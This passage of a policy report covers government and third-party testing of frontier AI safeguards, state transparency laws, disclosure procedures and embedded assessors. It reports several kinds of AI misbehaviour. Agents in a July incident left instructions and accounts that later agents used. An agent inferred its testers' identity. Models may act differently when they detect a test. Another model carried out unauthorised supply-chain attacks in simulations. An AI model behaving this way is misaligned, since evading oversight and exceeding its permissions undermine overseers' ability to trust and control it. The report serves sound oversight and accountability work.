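| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They also rest on several assumptions.

The million uses have to resemble the requests in the test. If only one use in a thousand is a hacking request, Larkfield receives 1,000 of them a day and the limit falls to 10 failures. But real attackers keep trying until something works, then repeat it and perhaps share it, so a filter that blocks 99 percent of a varied test may stop almost nothing once a reliable trick spreads.

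The trials have to be independent. If the 300 requests are ten ideas with thirty wordings each, and the filter treats all wordings of an idea alike, officials have effectively run only ten trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. During the July incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, so AISI can't treat those runs as independent either.

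Testers must also recognise every failure, and Larkfield must release the same model and filter that they examined.

The hardest assumption to check is that the model behaves under test as it does in ordinary use. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in one of its closed test systems inferred the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite precautions. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better during the test, and more trials would not help because they would all measure that better behaviour. Testers can reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by making tasks look more like everyday work and comparing the results with records of real use.

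A short test is much better at finding a flaw than at ruling one out. One success by the testers proves the filter can fail. But if one request in a thousand gets through, 300 trials have only about a 26 percent chance of finding one that does.

### Reporting, repairing and testing again

When testers find a flaw, they tell the developer, which tries to fix it and then lets them attack again. British testers repeated this process on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025, with meetings roughly every week. OpenAI said that by the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and set off so many alarms that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after figure, such as the hours an expert needed to get past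 them, would have been better evidence.

Anthropic likewise let the American and British teams attack several versions of its filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The redesign that followed one of these attacks mattered more than the individual patches. A company under time pressure will be tempted to block only the exact attack in the report and leave similar attacks working. Testers should therefore use variations the company has not seen in the second test, and should not hand over their whole method with the first report.

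It is harder to say how often government testing has this effect. NIST has counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations, without saying how many found a serious flaw or led a company to change anything. Most of the repairs described publicly in some detail date from 2025. The British institute's 2026 publications focus more on what models can do than on what developers fixed. Its staff have also tested the monitoring systems that developers use internally on their own models, which no outsider could do without the companies' help.

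### Continuing after release

CAISI found the two ChatGPT Agent flaws in the product that customers were already using. OpenAI had given the centre early access, which helped its experts understand how the system worked. But they carried out the attack after launch, and would have missed the flaws if the partnership had ended at release.

AISI suggests testing a model again after a major update, when its developer connects it to new tools such as web search, or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out hidden abilities. Old results can go out of date quickly. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The July incident came seven months later. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried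 out unauthorised software supply chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

After release, officials can use a model as ordinary customers do, but they depend on the developer for anything more. In the company's monitoring, a tester's attacks on a public product look like a criminal's, so OpenAI had to turn off its account bans for the British team. The developer also holds the best evidence on whether safeguards work, namely its records of what millions of users attempt. Anthropic runs the nuclear filter it developed with the American government on real conversations with Claude, and reports that early data look good. An agreement could require developers to report regularly how often such filters fail, with users' details removed.

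### The American request to test first

The British institute's access is voluntary, although the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI. In September 2026, a request from another government was apparently enough to interrupt that access.

Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. They relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request came from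 the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it let partners have the models, "because they're American companies," the senior official explained.

This offers a more direct explanation than the July incident of why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying, and the company had announced that it was coordinating wider access with the US government. Anthropic declined to comment on the request.

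On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that the companies could again share models with the institute before release. Reuters' account of the story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), included no immediate comment from the White House or either company. The reversal is therefore less well sourced than the original request.

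The American reasoning is understandable, since a model that can find unknown flaws in software becomes more dangerous as more people get access to it, and the institute had just lost control of some agents. But if American officials keep a model for 20 of the last 30 days before launch, the British have only ten days to test it. If the British get it only after launch, they miss the period when the developer can still change its safeguards before customers depend on them, as Ticong pointed out. The two teams could test at the same time and exchange urgent findings.

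The arrangement would also remove a useful second opinion. A foreign team with its own copy of the model would make it harder for political leaders to use the American centre's informal reporting line to the White House to play down a bad result.

### When the result is bad and the developer wants to release

Suppose officials bypass Larkfield's filter ten days before launch, and Larkfield decides to release the model anyway. Neither CAISI nor the British institute can forbid the release, but they can still take several steps, beginning with the mildest.

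The testers can bypass the engineers and report the finding in writing to the chief executive and the board. They can propose a smaller release, such as one limited to a few hundred approved customers or one without the tools that let the model act on a network. If Larkfield still refuses, they can warn the agencies that protect hospitals, banks and power companies, so that likely victims can prepare. They can also refer the matter to officials with legal powers. As a last resort, they can tell the public, without explaining how the attack works, that they found a serious problem and that the company is releasing the model anyway. They can do this only if their agreement permits it, and a confidentiality clause may well forbid it.

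The American government has used stronger measures than any of these, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from the two developers. So a developer that ignores the government's testers takes a real risk. But political leaders decide whether to act on the testers' findings, and they may act on a minor one or ignore a grave one.

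Public evidence on how companies respond to evaluation findings is discouraging. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and specialist organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of them (86 percent). Governments took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one led to binding action. The study could not count fixes that companies made privately, and government testers working under an agreement probably get more of these than an academic who publishes a paper. The 86 percent figure may therefore overstate how often developers fail to respond, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

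OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as a source of "additional evidence" for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. On that view, the developer weighs the evidence and makes the decision. Officials who want more influence should settle the consequences of a bad result before they see the model, when neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The agreement could define which results count as serious and require Larkfield to respond to one in writing within five working days. The response would have to give either a fix and a retest date, or Larkfield's reasons for releasing the model anyway, signed by a senior executive. Larkfield could still launch on time, but the executive would know that a court or parliamentary inquiry might later ask for the letter.

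## Deciding what must be published and what stays confidential

A letter explaining why Larkfield released a flawed model puts little pressure on the company if only Larkfield and one agency read it. Testing agreements seldom give anyone else a right to see such a letter. In the United States, outsiders' rights to information from frontier developers come mostly from state laws, which require developers to publish some facts about their models and report others to state officials in confidence.

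### What the transparency laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's heaviest duties do not apply until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a template, and much of their wording is identical. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar issues in a different way.

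| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, or by the Commission's decision |
| Revenue needed for the main duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
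| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full safety framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), a state law, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its protection against model theft and the risks of using the model inside the company. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Frontier developers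 with less revenue have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits what these reports contain. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. Read literally, this leaves out a criminal who directs Larkfield's model step by step through a hospital's network. The state laws therefore require the least disclosure about the danger that federal officials examine most closely, and they examine it in secret.

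A developer must publish its report when it makes a model available to a third party for use, but not when it does so mainly for evaluation. Larkfield can therefore give its model to government testers without publishing anything. If it then lets a group of banks use the model on 1 June and everyone else on 1 July, its report is due on 1 June. A model that never leaves the company requires no public report. The developer only sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

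State officials can't easily share what they receive. All three states exempt incident reports and these summaries from their public records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from 2027. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Because there are only a handful of developers, the anonymised figures may be either easy to trace to one of them or too vague to use.

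A developer may redact the published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These grounds are reasonable, but the developer applies them itself, and no state official routinely compares the redacted and original versions. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to a check, because it allows an independent auditor to read the unredacted documents under security rules that the developer can set.

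European officials can demand far more information than Californian ones. Developers that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, in most cases by the time of release. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public in Europe may therefore be entitled to less safety information than the public in California.

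### How much the fines matter

Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and private citizens can't sue under the Act. For the smallest large developers, with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

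Suppose Larkfield must make a $10 million repair if it discloses a flaw, and the law fines it only for concealment. If it hides the flaw and is caught, it pays for both the repair and the fine. With an American fine of $1 million, Larkfield can therefore expect to save money by hiding the flaw unless the chance of discovery is above 91 percent (10/11). A $3 million fine lowers this threshold to 77 percent. A fine of 60 million, the European maximum for a company with a turnover of 2 billion, lowers it to 14 percent (ignoring the difference between dollars and euros). Prosecutors may be able to count several violations, and a proven lie would damage Larkfield's reputation. But the American fines alone are unlikely to persuade a company to reveal an expensive problem.

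Legislators weakened these laws to get them passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the sponsors of California's law had met opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York did keep one useful power, which lets its new office, paid for by the large developers, consider requiring further publication without another statute.

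### When published information changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen policies that require organisations to publish information, from nutrition labels to financial reports. It finds that disclosure often fails because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to its intended users. For disclosure to work, readers have to use the information in a decision they already make, such as where to eat or what to buy. The organisation then has to notice that their choices have changed and improve in response.

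Los Angeles became a favourite example of mandatory disclosure. From 1998, restaurants there had to display a hygiene grade in the window, where customers could see it before choosing. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up with better data. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Even a simple public grade may therefore do less than its supporters hoped.

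A frontier safety report is much harder to use than a hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Few people choose a chatbot by reading a summary of its biological risk assessment. The more likely readers are insurers, large customers, journalists, rival developers and prosecutors, and they need comparable figures. The state laws require every large developer to summarise its results, but let each one choose its own tests and thresholds. Illinois would make the summaries machine-readable, which helps researchers collect them, but companies could still mean different things by "high risk".

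Voluntary promises have produced patchy disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that two years after the promise, outsiders still couldn't tell whether a company was protecting its weights, though it may have good security that it hasn't disclosed.

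The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, measures openness more broadly. Its researchers give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately, on subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of a model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers had added new items and new companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the big frontier developers scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

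There is some evidence of how outsiders use SB 53, though it is too early to know whether the law has made models safer. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had classed as a high cyber risk. The group said OpenAI's published safety framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

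The accusation was possible because OpenAI had published both its promise and its risk rating. A small group with no special access could compare the two, and the law gave the attorney general a reason to investigate the difference. The dispute also shows a weakness in making a company's own framework enforceable. A developer that writes a precise promise can be caught breaking it, so its lawyers will prefer a vague one. The developer is also allowed to lower its standards, as long as it publishes a justification. State officials could reduce this problem by setting a few questions that every developer must answer in its framework with a number or a plain yes or no.

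### The halt in CAISI's public reports

The American government used to publish some of what its testers found. In November 2024, its AI Safety Institute and the British institute released a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 percent. A hospital choosing a model could use figures like these, which no developer had supplied.

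By August 2026 these reports had stopped, and members of Congress wanted to know why. Neither CAISI nor the White House has publicly explained the halt. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes it to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and gives national security as his reason. ValueTheMarkets is a small investment website, so its account needs confirmation from a stronger source. When ABC News published the Associated Press's story on the centre in November, the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

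National security can justify withholding parts of a report, but a complete halt to publication is hard to defend on that ground. The UK AI Security Institute tests many of the same models as the Americans, and in 2026 it published GPT-5.5's scores on hacking tasks and an account of its own July incident. Nobody has shown that these publications revealed dangerous secrets, which suggests the Americans could publish something similar.

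The old system was also flawed, because CAISI could choose which evaluations to release. The DeepSeek report criticised a foreign rival of the companies that CAISI works with. An agency with that freedom will be tempted to publish findings that suit the government and withhold the rest. It would be fairer for CAISI to publish the same short record for every model it tests, giving the version, the dates, the subjects tested, the severity of the worst finding and whether the developer fixed it.

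Some information about the arrangements has also become harder to find. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page announcing the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain the removal, but the link later led to CAISI's site, so it may have been routine website maintenance.

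### The unpublished testing framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 by its early August 2026 deadline. An official confirmed this but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, Forlini reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" because the government was using secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

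More than a month later, the framework was still not public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require officials to publish it.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some parts of the framework than for others. Officials have good reason to hide the exact hacking tasks, since a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. But according to Axios, the framework was also expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and non-disclosure. A hacker would learn very little from the standard terms on these subjects. Keeping the document from outsiders also doesn't stop companies from gaming it, because those with the strongest motive have already read it.

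The secrecy also hurts competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A new company can't prepare for a review whose terms only its larger rivals know. Allied governments also did not know whether they could qualify as "trusted partners" under the order.

The Freedom of Information Act lets Americans request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested records about the government's AI testing framework, then sued for them. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*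 reported that in November the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September. After three months, the law had produced some records but not the rules themselves. An agency can avoid this kind of dispute by promising in advance to publish its framework.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. The companies and the government had been talking since the summer. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption, but thought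 they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to stop this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards that the government developed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to such standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.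 *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they have limited access to the research.

This was probably a sensible division for the mathematical findings themselves. The public learned that a problem exists, how urgent it is and what to do about it, while attackers did not get the method. It is harder to judge whether the warning came soon enough. Organisations need years to replace their encryption, so each month of silence left them less time to do so, but an earlier warning might have prompted other governments to look for the same flaws. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against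 slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

The government could have disclosed that it made a request to the companies without revealing any mathematics, but the public learned of it from journalists. Outsiders still don't know its exact terms, what would have happened to a company that refused, or how long any pause was supposed to last. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He says this resembles "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well.

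If his account is right, the companies disclosed a serious finding, experts at the NSA could question it, and officials were willing to hold models back. The partnership would then have more force than the voluntary documents suggest, and it would meet much of the accountability test for the developers. But outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated the companies equally or stopped the right models. The state laws would not have helped them find out, because the models were unreleased and any report on their internal use would have gone to officials in confidence.

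### A procedure for dividing the information

Officials and companies often argue over whether to release a whole report. It is easier to agree if they split the report into separate facts and go through them in this order:

1. Publish the fact unless someone can name a specific harm that publication would cause. Embarrassment does not count, and neither does an unexplained appeal to national security.
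2. If the harm would end once someone fixes a problem, delay publication until then, and set a final date.
3. If the harm comes from a few details, redact them and state what kind of detail is missing and why.
4. If the dangerous details run all through a document, publish a summary, and have someone who has read the original confirm that it is fair.
5. If even a summary would help an attacker, show everything to a reviewer with a security clearance who works for neither the developer nor the agency. The reviewer then confirms in public that the secret material exists and that there is good reason to withhold it.

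Google's Project Zero, which searches for software flaws, shows how delayed publication can work. The team gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and usually allows another 30 for users to install the fix before it publishes the details. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. This gives attackers a small clue, but it prevents a company from quietly ignoring the report.

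The same deadline won't suit every AI finding. Larkfield runs its filter on its own computers, so it can repair the filter for every customer at once, and 30 days may be enough. Replacing weak encryption involves thousands of organisations and takes years. If the finding is a dangerous ability, such as the model being good at breaking into networks, Larkfield can't remove it without making the model worse. Waiting for a repair would delay publication indefinitely, so it is better to publish a summary.

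The agreement also has to settle what happens when the two sides disagree or do nothing. Within a week of the finding, the developer could propose what to publish and what to keep confidential, and the agency could object. If they can't agree, the reviewer decides. When a delay runs out and nobody has renewed it with written reasons, the fact becomes public. Without this default, officials can avoid risk by staying silent, since they may be blamed for anything that follows publication.

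Security agencies raise the serious objection that facts which are harmless on their own can become dangerous in combination. For example, an attacker who knows the date of a repair can compare the model's answers before and after it to work out what the testers found. Someone should therefore read the whole package once before publication to check what it reveals. This risk justifies changing the timing or removing a date, but seldom withholding everything.

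### Who sees what: Larkfield's filter

Suppose government testers get past Larkfield's hacking filter ten days before the planned launch. Larkfield releases the model on time, but only to a few hundred approved customers. It repairs the filter within a month, the testers confirm the repair, and Larkfield opens the model to everyone.

| Information | Larkfield and the testers | Cleared reviewer | Hospitals, banks and other likely targets | The public |
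|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version officials tested, and when | At once | At once | At the limited launch | At the limited launch |
| The model can take over a company network from one employee's account | At once | At once | Before the limited launch | At the limited launch, in summary |
| Testers found a serious weakness in the safeguards | At once | At once | Before the limited launch | At the limited launch, without naming the filter |
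| How often the attack worked | At once | At once | After the repair | After the repair |
| The exact requests that got through | At once | On request | Never | Never; a general description after the repair |
| The internal design of the filter | At once | On request | Never | Redacted, with a note that it is a trade secret |
| Intelligence about real attackers | The testers, and Larkfield staff with clearance | On request | Warning signs to watch for | Never; the reviewer confirms that it exists |
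| Larkfield's written response | At once | At once | After the repair | After the repair, with redactions |

Telling the public about an unrepaired weakness is the most debatable entry. The risk is small here because only approved customers can use the model. If Larkfield had released the model to everyone, the agency might reasonably warn the likely targets first and wait a few days before telling the public. The agency should not wait for a repair, because Larkfield has refused to make one.

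Officials need a channel for warning hospitals and banks. One possibility is the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created under the Treasury, which coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. It handles flaws in ordinary software, but officials could use the same contacts to warn about a weakness in a model's safeguards.

Most of the right-hand column would fit on one page, which matters for a centre with CAISI's budget. SB 53 already requires Larkfield to publish some of it if the danger meets the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

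### The federal effort to displace state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. The Trump administration and many AI companies want it to do this for AI, arguing that developers can't follow fifty different sets of rules. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. That case does not concern frontier safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026 despite the administration's strong opposition, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

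A bipartisan draft in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden certain state laws and replaced them with a federal framework. Neither that draft nor the later Senate negotiations had produced a law by early December, so the three state laws stand. Larkfield should plan to comply with all of them.

Davis Wright Tremaine emphasises how closely the three state laws match, which seems a more accurate description for frontier developers than Skadden's "emerging patchwork". The laws cover the same models and companies and largely the same documents, so one set of publications can satisfy most of the duties. They differ mainly on audits and the deadlines for reporting incidents. The complaint about conflicting rules is stronger for the many other state laws on AI, which cover areas ranging from hiring to insurance.

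A single federal law could still be an improvement if it required at least as much publication and had larger fines. The danger is removing the state duties first and leaving only voluntary testing agreements in their place. The public would then lose access to documents it can read today, and it would not see the results of the testing.

### Whether partnership replaces disclosure or feeds it

Under an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, a partnership with government could replace publication. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer could instead qualify by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Larkfield might then sign an agreement, publish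 nothing and keep this protection. The bill is separate from SB 315, which has no such provision.

The laws that the states passed make a narrower concession. In California and New York, officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules for reporting incidents, and a developer may then follow those rules instead. The developer must still publish its safety framework and its reports on new models. New York also requires copies of the federal incident reports. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 would let developers follow federal rules in place of the whole Act, but only if those rules include independent audits that are at least as strict.

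This arrangement could strengthen federal partnership. Guidance from an agency such as CAISI is normally voluntary, but if a state designates that guidance and Larkfield chooses to follow it, any failure to meet it violates state law. CAISI's experts could write technical rules that a state attorney general could enforce. A private testing agreement would not qualify because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

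Testing can also improve what a developer publishes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If CAISI has shown Larkfield that its safeguards fail in a way that could cause a catastrophe, Larkfield would risk breaking the law by telling the public that they work. Without the test, it might have made the same claim in good faith. But the prosecutor would need to learn of the test result, and a confidentiality clause makes that less likely.

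Secrecy rules can weaken the state laws even if Congress never overrides them. These laws allow redactions for national security and for compliance with federal law. If officials classify a test result, Larkfield can leave it out of its public report and may have no legal way to include it. A developer that dislikes a finding would then have reason to hope the government classifies it. A partnership agreement can prevent much of this by stating that all the developer's duties to publish still apply, that officials will classify only the specific details that could cause harm, and that they will prepare an unclassified summary of each serious finding in time for the developer's report.

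## Adding verification that neither company nor agency controls

In an August 2026 public report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in a private version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, though an overall speedup above two seemed plausible.

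The public knows about the difference because Anthropic let METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

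Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. Nobody could have noticed this from the public report alone, and officials who received the same summary would not have been able to either. An independent assessor can compare what a developer tells officials and the public with what the developer knows. It can also check officials' claims, such as how thorough a government test was.

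### Five questions about independence

A developer or an agency can control an assessor in several ways, so it helps to ask five questions about any arrangement:

1. Who pays it?
2. Who chooses it?
3. Who sets the scope of its work?
4. Who can redact its report?
5. Who can publish the results?

An assessor that relies on a company for its next contract has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment there that assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,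 so it doesn't show how much the source of pay alone mattered.

A developer can also weaken an honest assessor's work by restricting what the assessor examines or what gets published. Larkfield, the invented developer, might let an assessor examine everything except its model's ability to attack networks, or allow a full examination and then redact the results.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Illinois audits from 2028 | CAISI |
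|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing | The developer | The federal government |
| Who chooses? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The developer, within legal limits | The government, though a developer can decline |
| Who sets the scope? | An agreement covering risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI and each assessor; OpenAI decides on extra access | The law | CAISI and the developer, under the commerce secretary's directives |
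| Who can redact? | Anthropic, in categories set in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information | The developer, on grounds in the law | The government; developers' rights are not public |
| Who can publish? | METR, without a company veto | The assessors, with limits | The law requires publication of a redacted report | The government, which has stopped publishing its model reports |

METR's staff at Anthropic are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of employees. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't make everything public, so it shows evaluators the information and lets them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI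 Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can require METR to redact things like customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The arrangements announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four assessors, the research nonprofit Transluce, also wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can test a handful of models, read the models' raw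 reasoning and review selected safety tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant them more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious restriction, because the public also learns least about those models from state transparency laws. The full report will go to a safety committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The published terms don't mention giving a copy to a government agency.

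Two other assessors will look at how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect it. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company block an employee's warning that Apollo can't confirm on its own. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It has more freedom than Apollo and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

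The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well help make the models safer, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

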